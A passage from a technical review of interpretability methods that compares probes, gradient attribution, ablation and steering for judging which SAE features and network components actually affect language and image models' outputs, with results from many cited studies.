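The Stein residual measures the difference between the slope fitted across prompts and the average gradient at those prompts. Suppose an activation is either 0 or 1, and the output jumps from 0 to 1 as the activation passes 0.5. The fitted slope is 1, but the gradient is zero on every prompt because the output is flat around both activation values. The residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations or if the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution.

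In this example, the probe better predicts the effect of a full ablation, since taking the activation from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1. We can't tell from a gap between the two numbers which one is wrong, so we need to run real interventions.

The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's feature varies with something else that the intervention doesn't change. Suppose two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first has a slope of 1, but changing the first by itself does nothing. This could easily happen in SAEs, which often spread one concept over several related features. The term also covers differences in position. A probe typically uses the activations at the last token of a prompt, while ablation removes a feature wherever it is active. If a feature is active only at earlier tokens, the probe predicts that ablating it will have no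 effect, even if the real effect is large.

The edit–gradient covariance matters when a feature is active mostly on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to it. Suppose its activation is 10 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, and the gradient is 1 on that prompt and zero on the rest. Ablation changes the activation by −1 on average, and the average gradient is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives −0.1. But the true average effect is −1, because the entire change of −10 occurs on the prompt where the gradient is 1. Steering changes the activation by the same amount on every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

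### Checking the predictions against real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on four models, each with one SAE, using tasks such as naming a country's capital and subtracting two-digit numbers. For features selected by FDFI, the attribution score was typically only 3–5% as large as the probe's coefficient.

For small steering steps, the attribution scores matched the measured effects almost exactly. For features chosen for their large coefficients, the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times larger than the measured effects. The attribution scores were almost guaranteed to match, because a gradient by definition describes the effect of small steps. Ablation is a harder test because the size of the change depends on the feature's activation. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the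 output.

| Model | Gradient correct | Probe correct | Features that only the probe rates near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The probe did worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In the first three models, the probe predicted almost no effect for about a third of the features, even though the gradient predicted an effect. Nearly all of these features were inactive at the last token, the only one the probe used. Such near-zero predictions were rare in Llama, where the probe was still right only 35% of the time, but that model contributed just 23 cases. Probes that averaged activations over all positions did predict an effect for most of these features, but they still overstated the effects overall.

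The choice of score also affected which features looked best for steering. In 28 comparisons with steering strength set to each feature's highest observed activation, the attribution score ranked the most effective of the FDFI-selected features first 16 times, compared with three times for FDFI's own ranking and once for the probe's coefficient. At five times that strength, most attribution scores were wrong by more than half of their own value.

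Guo and colleagues also selected up to ten features per task and ablated them together on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients for every model and task. They also had larger effects on average than FDFI's sets in three of the four models. FDFI's sets had larger effects in Gemma-2-2B, so a method that uses only activations and outputs can still find features that affect the model's behaviour.

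### Features that detect and features that promote

A feature's strongest activations may come from one kind of text while its direction promotes another. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured these two roles separately for 100 features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to a feature's direction, to list the 20 tokens each feature would promote most. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the probability of a token from the list.

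Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Features in between often scored low on both.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no useful effect. A feature in layer 22 for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

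However, when Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers turn information about the current word into a prediction of the next one, so a feature that detects a word can influence the output without promoting that word. A feature with a low output score doesn't directly promote the tokens on its list, but it may still be important.

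Arad and colleagues then used output scores to filter the features for AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores text on whether it includes the intended concept, is fluent and follows instructions. The table shows average scores for steering Gemma-2-9B, where higher is better.

| Layer | AxBench's published SAE result | Arad and colleagues, no filter | Features with an output score of at least 0.1 |
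|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement the paper reports is relative to the published results. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered results, the scores rose by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features scored too low, so they don't show that every concept has a good steering feature. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

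When steering with several features, a high-ranking feature may not work well with the others. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that adding more top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering under any ranking method. Keeping the top half of the selection and drawing the rest at random from nearby ranks sometimes worked better than the original selection. Evci found a similar pattern when deleting weights.

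### Describing features by their effects

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a description based on the texts that strongly activate a feature also captures how the feature affects the model's output. They had a language model write these descriptions and compared them with two other kinds it wrote, one based on the tokens that the feature's direction promotes under the logit lens and the other on the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is amplified.

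In the input test, another language model used the description to write sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that shouldn't. The description passed if the sentences meant to activate the feature did so more on average than the others. In the output test, the researchers generated three sets of texts, one while amplifying the feature and one while amplifying each of two random features. A language model then had to pick the set that fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

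For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 55–57% for the two alternatives. Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, they passed it 86% of the time, compared with 71–74% for the alternatives. Combining all the evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

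One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it promoted the concept of war. Combining these two descriptions suggests that the feature contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a role that neither description would reveal alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared activation-based and logit-lens descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, one description added to the other or described a broader concept. The comparison included only features whose descriptions had passed both tests, so it probably overstates how often the two agree.

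Activation rankings also depend on the dataset. Researchers call a feature dead if it is never active on the texts they have collected. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens and descriptions from their output-based methods to write new prompts for such features in Gemma-2-2B. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of these features needed only a single suitable token after the start-of-text marker.

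### Active features and influential features

Larger SAEs have more features that are active at least occasionally, but the number with a clear influence on the output may grow more slowly. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared SAEs with between 16,384 and 1,048,576 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They counted a feature as causal if its average absolute attribution score exceeded a threshold. From the smallest SAE to the largest, the number of active features grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number of causal features grew 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427.

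Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that 2% of the features in the smallest SAE would pass, which determined the starting figure of 328. They reset it in the same way for Gemma-2-9B and for eight layers of Gemma-2-2B and got 328 every time, so the identical counts can't be used to judge whether the models or layers are alike. For the larger SAEs on the original layer, they kept the threshold fixed, so the method did not predetermine the growth to 1,427.

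But that growth depends heavily on the threshold. The number of causal features grew 12-fold with a threshold three tenths as high, and 21-fold with a threshold a tenth as high, which was faster than the number of active features grew. The result therefore failed the test that Sarkar and Deka had preregistered, which required less than tenfold growth at four of five thresholds. An appendix reports 4.0- to 4.7-fold growth for thresholds down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

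Larger SAEs also tend to split one feature into several narrower ones, each of which may fall below the threshold even if their combined effect is unchanged. So the slower growth is only weak evidence that most of the extra features are unimportant.

Sarkar and Deka also tested whether frequently active features are more likely to be causal, using 20 SAEs of four types. In TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the highest activations for each token, the rank correlation between frequency and causality was 0.74. In the other three types, it was between −0.70 and −0.10, so rarely active features were more likely to count as causal. They suggest that TopK SAEs differ because their rule for keeping activations links how often a feature is active to how strongly it activates. Ranking features by how often they are active could therefore help find causal features in one type of SAE but do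 worse than a random ranking in another.

All these results use attribution scores to identify causal features. In a check on 1,000 random features, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching, and the agreement was better among the highest-scoring 5%. But the correlation was only 0.36 with zero-ablation and 0.19 with mean-ablation, and the mean-ablation correlation was not clearly different from zero. Ablating a feature that counts as causal here may therefore have little effect, although rankings by ablation can also be unstable.

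### Where activation improves the choice

Ignoring activation can also lead to poor choices of features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under instructions to judge factual statements incorrectly. They started from a probe that separates true from false statements by their position along one direction in layer 20. They then chose 16 of the layer's 16,384 SAE features by each of several methods, ablated them, and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False".

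| How they chose the 16 features | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Match with the probe's direction, combined with activation | 17.6% |
| High in both the direction ranking and the gradient ranking | 12.1% |
| Match with the probe's direction only | 6.1% |
| Gradient only | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

Tiwari and colleagues chose the activation-aware set with a learned mask. They multiplied each feature's activation by how well the feature matched the probe's direction, which gives the feature's contribution to the probe's output. They then trained a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature to reproduce that output, penalising the sum of the weights to keep the number of features small. Only three of the resulting 16 features were also among the 16 whose directions best matched the probe's.

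The gradient ranking, a sensitivity score, did poorly. It measured how fast the output would change with each feature's activation, but not whether the feature was active. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, whatever its gradient. An attribution score would have given inactive features zero, but Tiwari and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't test a ranking by activation alone, so their results support combining activation with other information but don't show how well activation works by itself.

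Other results from the same experiment are evidence against using size alone as a measure of importance. The 16 features that best matched the probe's direction accounted for 13.9% of the residual stream's length, compared with 5.7% for the set that ranked high on both direction and gradient. But ablating the first set switched only half as many answers as ablating the second.

Removing the probe's whole direction switched 18.1% of the answers, so the model used this direction. The learned mask might do much worse with a probe whose direction the model doesn't use. The study also covers only one model, layer and task.

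*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of ranking features for steering DINOv3, an image model. DINOv3 represents an image as a grid of patches plus one token that summarises the whole image. The researchers wanted to control features of the summary token by steering features of the patches. They ranked the patch features either by activation times sensitivity or by sensitivity alone.

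When Gu and colleagues selected the 128 patch features with the highest sensitivity, 96% of them were inactive throughout the part of the image they were changing. Steering with these features became less effective at high strengths, and it changed other summary features more than steering with the activation-weighted selection did. With only a few features or small steps, however, selecting by sensitivity alone worked slightly better.

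This fits the approximate formula for steering, which holds for small steps and in which only sensitivity matters. With larger steps, adding many features that are absent from the image probably produces combinations of activations that don't normally occur in the model, so the gradient no longer predicts the effect. Choosing features that are already active helps to avoid this.

For one summary feature, Gu and colleagues list the eight patch features with the highest product of activation and sensitivity. The features' activations vary by a factor of about 30, from 11 to 340, and their sensitivities by a factor of about five. A product mostly follows whichever factor varies more, so activation largely determined the order here. The second-ranked feature, for example, was 146th by sensitivity but had the second-highest activation of the eight. Activation can be a good substitute for an attribution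 score when it varies much more than sensitivity, but eight features chosen by their product are not enough to tell how common this is.

Even the top feature in that list was a poor choice for precise control, because changing it alone altered almost the whole picture. It is active mainly on the background and seems to indicate an object elsewhere in the image.

The difference between ablation and steering is clearest in a small artificial network whose true features are known. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained SAEs on such a network and looked for SAE features whose directions matched the true ones. Of 22 matches, 2 in a well-trained SAE and 17 in a badly trained one were never active when the true feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. Some of them could still steer the network precisely. This happened when two true features pointed in opposite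 directions and the SAE represented both with one direction. SAE activations can't be negative, so the SAE feature was active for only one of the pair, but steering along its direction controlled both.

### What activation rankings are still good for

Activations remain good evidence about what a feature responds to. Gu and colleagues asked a language model to predict which of two similar images would activate a feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. For DINOv3 features on a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy was 66.3% when the language model saw the images that activated the feature most. Adding images that barely activated it raised accuracy to 73.0%. Adding reconstructed images that showed the effect of turning the feature up and down raised it only to 74.8%. The test favours evidence from activations because the language model has to predict activation.

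The reconstructions could still help show what a feature responded to when the other images were ambiguous. The strongest examples for one feature showed birds with pale tails, but the feature might also have responded to the tail's position or to birds in flight. Increasing the feature's activation made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature responded to colour.

Activation is also enough if the aim is to predict a behaviour rather than change it. A monitor that warns of likely mistakes needs features whose activations correlate with mistakes, whether or not the features cause them. The correlation must hold on new inputs, and a feature that is never active when the concept is present, like some of those Bal found, would be useless to the monitor.

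Researchers choosing features to ablate or steer can use activation rankings to list candidates, as Guo and colleagues recommend. They can then compute attribution scores with one backward pass per prompt and test the most promising candidates directly. If they plan to ablate, they can exclude any feature that is inactive at every position in the prompts they care about. They have to check every position because a feature that is inactive at the last token can still affect the answer through an earlier token.

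## How far can gradient and ablation scores be trusted?

Gradient and ablation scores can both misrepresent what a component does in the undisturbed network. Gradients can miss a component whose effect appears only after a large change, and single ablations can miss a component if another can compensate for its loss. In SAEs, a feature can also rank high under ablation because of chance in one training run.

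### Flat spots and cancelling paths

Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions in a text, and the first scores 5 points higher than the second. The first position then gets 99.3% of the attention. If we patch in a key vector that makes the first position score 5 points lower than the second, its share falls to 0.7%. But the gradient predicts a fall of only about 7 percentage points, because near the starting point the share hardly changes with the score. This problem is called saturation, and it occurs when the curve is flat where we measure the gradient and steep further along.

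Kramár and colleagues identified saturation as one of two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. They worry more about misses than about false positives because researchers can actually patch the top-ranked components and discard any that don't matter, but they never test the components with low scores.

One remedy for saturated attention is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all the keys and queries takes less computation than two extra forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B with a prompt about a city and its country, it found many of the important attention components that the gradient alone had missed.

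The other common reason is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. When they block the layer that carries the −9.9, the estimate rises to 10, so the component no longer looks unimportant.

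Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on the three worst misses among the neurons that the remedy corrected. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total effect for one neuron and 12.2 times for another, as expected if effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so its miss needs another explanation, perhaps two indirect paths that cancelled. Cancellation depends on the details of a prompt, so it matters less in averages over many prompts. They therefore recommend AtP*, which combines both remedies, mainly for studying a single pair of prompts.

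### Averaging the gradient along the way

Integrated gradients is a more general remedy for saturation. It uses the average gradient between the old activation a and the new one a′, instead of the gradient at one end:

effect = (a′ − a) × average gradient between a and a′

In the attention example, the gradient is close to zero at both ends but rises to 0.25 in the middle. Its average is about 0.099, and multiplying this by the change of −10 gives the correct fall of 0.99. For a single component, the formula becomes exact as the number of points along the path grows.

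A second remedy keeps the gradient at the starting point but adds the curvature term from the Taylor series, as Le Cun and colleagues did for weights. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the two remedies. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model has to work out who receives an object.

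| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

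Adding a curvature term in one step made the estimates for Pythia-410M on the names task much worse, because the change was too large for a quadratic approximation. Splitting the change into five steps fixed this. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and adding the curvature term moved it up to 12th.

Both remedies should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. On factual prompts, they agree closely with each other but remain far from the measured effects. Curvature probably can't explain the remaining error, so the scores may have estimated a different quantity from the one the patching measured.

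Zhang and Wang argue that correcting only the first step after the patched component, as AtP* does for attention, is not enough because most of the error arises later in the network. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is good evidence against correcting a neuron's score with the curvature of its activation function. It is weaker evidence against AtP*, which they didn't test and which recomputes attention weights exactly.

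These remedies can take more computation than the measurement they replace. With ten steps, integrated gradients needs ten backward passes for every head on every prompt, which takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for the larger models. Patching the same head directly takes one forward pass. Integrated gradients saves computation only if we move many components along the path together, so that the same few passes give a score for each. But those scores then describe a joint change, which may differ from the effect of changing one component alone.

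### When other components take over

Even a perfect estimate of an ablation's effect can be a poor guide to what a component does. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The first was the layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, measured with the logit lens. The second was how much that score fell after resample ablation of the layer.

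In most layers, the second measure was smaller than the first, even though removing a layer takes away its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When the researchers removed an attention layer in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

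Ablation can reverse the ranking of two layers when later layers compensate for the one removed. If a layer contributes 10 points and later layers restore 70% of them, ablation measures an effect of 3. A layer that contributes 4 points without any compensation then looks more important.

McGrath and colleagues found two sources of compensation after ablating an attention layer. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its own contribution, as GPT-2's backup heads do. In other cases, late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the preferred answer lowered it less. The second source mattered more with depth and accounted for almost all of the compensation at layer 23. So a small ablation effect doesn't always mean that another component can perform the same function.

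This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Backup behaviour must therefore have at least one cause other than dropout, which researchers had suggested as the explanation for GPT-2's backup heads. The study tested only whole layers, in one model and with one kind of prompt, so the 70% figure may not hold for single heads or other tasks.

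One response is to steer instead of ablating. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied the SAE features that distinguish a chatbot's default assistant from characters it plays. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They suggest that several features share one concept, and that the model can recover the same information from other positions in the text. Steering avoids both problems because it adds to a direction, so its effect isn't masked when other features or positions still carry the same information.

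However, they give no figures for that check, and they steered with twice each feature's highest observed activation. Steering this strongly shows what a direction can make the model do, but not how much the model normally uses it, which is what an ablation is meant to measure.

The other response is to ablate a component together with its likely backups. In Nanda's example of a model that needs only one of two components, removing both would show that they matter. Finding the right group is difficult, but McGrath and colleagues' method offers a starting point. It shows which later layers increase their contribution after an ablation, and researchers can then remove those layers as well.

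### The most damaging features were the least repeatable

If a model depends on a feature, we would expect a second SAE trained on the same model to find it too. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on ten language models. They trained several SAEs on the same layer of each model with different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the training examples. They ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They counted a feature as shared with another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

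In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with the roughly 27 that would have had no match if the 50 had been chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of features with a match.

| Model | Share of variance in one direction | All features | Top 50 | Top 50 after removing that direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 47.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 |
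| GPT-2 | 97.0 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 94.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4 | 62.9 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1 | 58.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 58.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Seven of the ten models showed this reversal, but the two Gemma models did not. Across all the features in an SAE, importance and repeatability had a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19. The problem is concentrated among the top-ranked features, which are the ones researchers usually examine.

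The cause is the massive activations in many language models, which are so large that most of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction accurately to get a low error. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs could use at most 64 features at a time but had no penalty for large feature activations, so an SAE could build the dominant direction from several features that each pointed mostly in other directions.

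For example, suppose the SAE has to produce 10 units of the dominant direction. It could use one feature that points that way, with an activation of 10. Or it could use two features, each with an activation of 25. Each would contribute 5 units of the dominant direction and 24.5 units of a sideways direction, with the sideways parts pointing opposite ways. Those parts cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect in both cases. A second training run could just as well end up with a different sideways direction, so its features wouldn't match the first run's.

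If we ablate one feature of the pair, the reconstruction loses 5 units along the dominant direction and gains a sideways error of 24.5, for a squared error of 5² + 24.5² ≈ 625. If we ablate both, the reconstruction loses all 10 units but has no sideways error, so the squared error is only 100. Each feature looks very important when ablated alone because it no longer cancels the other's sideways component.

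Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 features per model that were partly aligned with the dominant direction. These features made up about 1% of those in use, and at most 2.6% of them had a match in another run. To see why removing them did so much damage, Delisle and Tan split each top feature's contribution into the part along the dominant direction and the part perpendicular to it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they measured how much the loss rose when they removed each part.

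| How they removed the top 50 features | Whole features | Dominant direction only | Sideways part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, effects added up | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| All together | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 |

Removing the features one at a time did almost all its damage through the sideways part. Removing them together did more damage through the dominant direction, which the model depends on. The total damage is about the same in both rows, so comparing the joint and individual effects of whole features would not have revealed the problem here.

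Removing the dominant direction before training largely solves this problem. Delisle and Tan subtracted that component from the activations, trained an SAE on the rest, and added the component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. The share of top-50 features with a match rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. The SAEs also reconstructed the rest of the activations better, by 34% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. The dominant direction had hidden reconstruction errors in Qwen's original SAEs, which explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

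For an existing SAE, researchers can exclude partly aligned features from the ranking. This removed 0.7% to 3.9% of features and worked about as well. In GPT-2, the average effect of ablating a top-50 feature fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the apparent importance had come from the excluded features.

Penalising large activations also helps. In the example, the pair's activations add up to 50, while the single aligned feature's activation is only 10. With such a penalty, the share of GPT-2's top 50 with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. But the number of partly aligned features grew from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The penalty evidently led different runs to learn similar features, but not single aligned ones, so the simple explanation is incomplete.

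Gradient scores had the same problem. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by activation times gradient, only 12.5% of GPT-2's top 50 features had a match, and none of Qwen's did. Even in the Gemma models, the top features matched less often than randomly chosen ones would. In Gemma-2-9B, 16% of them had a match, compared with 58% of all features. Integrated gradients gave similar results.

The replacement value mattered too. In GPT-2, when the researchers replaced a feature's activation at every token with a random value from its usual distribution, including zeros, 4% of the top 50 had a match. When they replaced it only where the feature was active, and only with positive values, 83% had a match. The second method probably leaves more of the cancellation intact, but in Pythia-1.4B it produced a match for only 27.5%.

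Repeatable features aren't necessarily useful. In one test, the researchers tried to change whether a model prefers "is" or "are" by patching five of its top features. Excluding the partly aligned features raised the success rate from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was about 65% whether or not those features were excluded.

### Scores that agree with each other

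Sensitivity scores that rank the same features highly aren't necessarily right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared three scores with real interventions on SAE features in GPT-2: SHAP, integrated gradients, and the gradient times the feature's distance from its average. SHAP is based on the average change from adding a feature to every possible group of the others. When either of two components is enough for a model, SHAP gives each of them half the credit, while single ablations give them none. The number of groups doubles with every extra feature, so SHAP has to be approximated for most models.

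The researchers trained a small neural network on 116 SAE features to predict whether a film review was positive, and used the three scores to explain its predictions. They then steered each feature in GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

The rank correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and the simple gradient score were 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for the simple gradient score. None of the three predicted whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The weights of a simpler linear probe predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.41.

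The scores measured importance in the small network, while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2. A score could be right about the small network and still fail this test if GPT-2 uses the features differently. In Guo and colleagues' tests, gradients of the language model's own output predicted direction much better. I would therefore take this result mainly as a warning against assuming that an explanation of a probe also holds for the model. The result also covers only one model, layer and task.

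In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, a feature whose activation had changed had a higher SHAP score than an unaffected one 79% of the time. This fell to 52%, barely better than chance, when they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

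### Keeping the answer but losing the evidence

Researchers sometimes try to explain a network's answer to one input by pruning the network until only the neurons needed for that answer remain. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) showed that the surviving neurons may have had nothing to do with the original answer.

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +3 from one neuron and −5 from another. The sum is negative, so the neuron is off. If we prune the second input, the sum becomes +3 and the neuron turns on. The neuron can now help produce the right answer, although it contributed nothing before.

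To show how many originally inactive neurons pruning can keep, Khakzar and colleagues designed a deliberately bad method. It repeatedly removed the active neurons with the smallest product of activation and gradient, but left alone any neuron that was off. They applied it to the image network VGG-16 on 1,000 photographs and kept a tenth of the neurons. About 69% of those had been off in the original network. With an existing pruning method in its usual form, the figure was about 8%, so the worst case is far from typical. The existing method kept more such neurons when it started from random settings.

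They also generated images that maximised the response of each pruned network. With a good selection of neurons, the image generated for a photograph of figs showed figs. With most of the pruning-based selections, including the one from the deliberately bad method, it looked like noise.

An alternative to recalculating scores after each deletion is to score all neurons once, in the original network, using activation times gradient or integrated gradients. A neuron that is off in that network always scores zero. Laurent and colleagues found that recalculating scores after each step improves pruning, where the aim is a small network that works. But recalculated scores can mislead when the aim is to explain an answer, because they describe a network that earlier deletions have already changed.

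### Checks for a ranking

Researchers can test a gradient-based ranking by ablating the top components and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to detect important components that the ranking placed too low. Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and use the results to limit how large a missed effect could be. This method assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is less reliable where some components can compensate for the loss of others.

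Exact measurements of some components can also correct the estimates for the rest. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They measured 256 neurons per layer of Gemma-2-9B, some of them chosen to represent the whole layer, and added the median error of that sample to every unmeasured estimate. The average error was 17–26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change the order of the unmeasured neurons, so the correction helps more with estimating the size of effects than with ranking them. Using many prompts, Zhang and colleagues also learned a separate correction for each attention head, which cut the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75–79%.

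The ablations should use more than one replacement value. Sarkar and Deka's attribution scores agreed well with activation patching but poorly with mean-ablation, and in Delisle and Tan's study, changing the replacement value changed which GPT-2 features ranked highest. A component that ranks highly whether it is replaced with zero, its average or values from other inputs is a safer choice than one that ranks highly with only one of these replacements.

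Ablating groups as well as single components helps to find backups and cancellation. If removing a group does more damage than the sum of the individual effects, its members may be backups for one another. If it does less, their contributions may cancel, or they may depend on one another. Even when the group effect equals the sum, backups or cancellation may be present, as the results for Qwen show.

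For SAE features, researchers should train a second SAE with a different seed and check how many of the top-ranked features have a match in it. The two SAEs must have different initial weights, because sharing them can be enough to produce matches. If the top-ranked features match less often than the rest, the ranking probably reflects the SAE more than the model.

Finally, researchers should choose components on one set of inputs and measure their effects on another. A component can still matter on inputs that are rare in both sets. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that had a real effect only when a particular name appeared in the prompt, and averaging over many names would give these components a low score. Checking the effects on each kind of input separately before discarding a component can help identify such cases.
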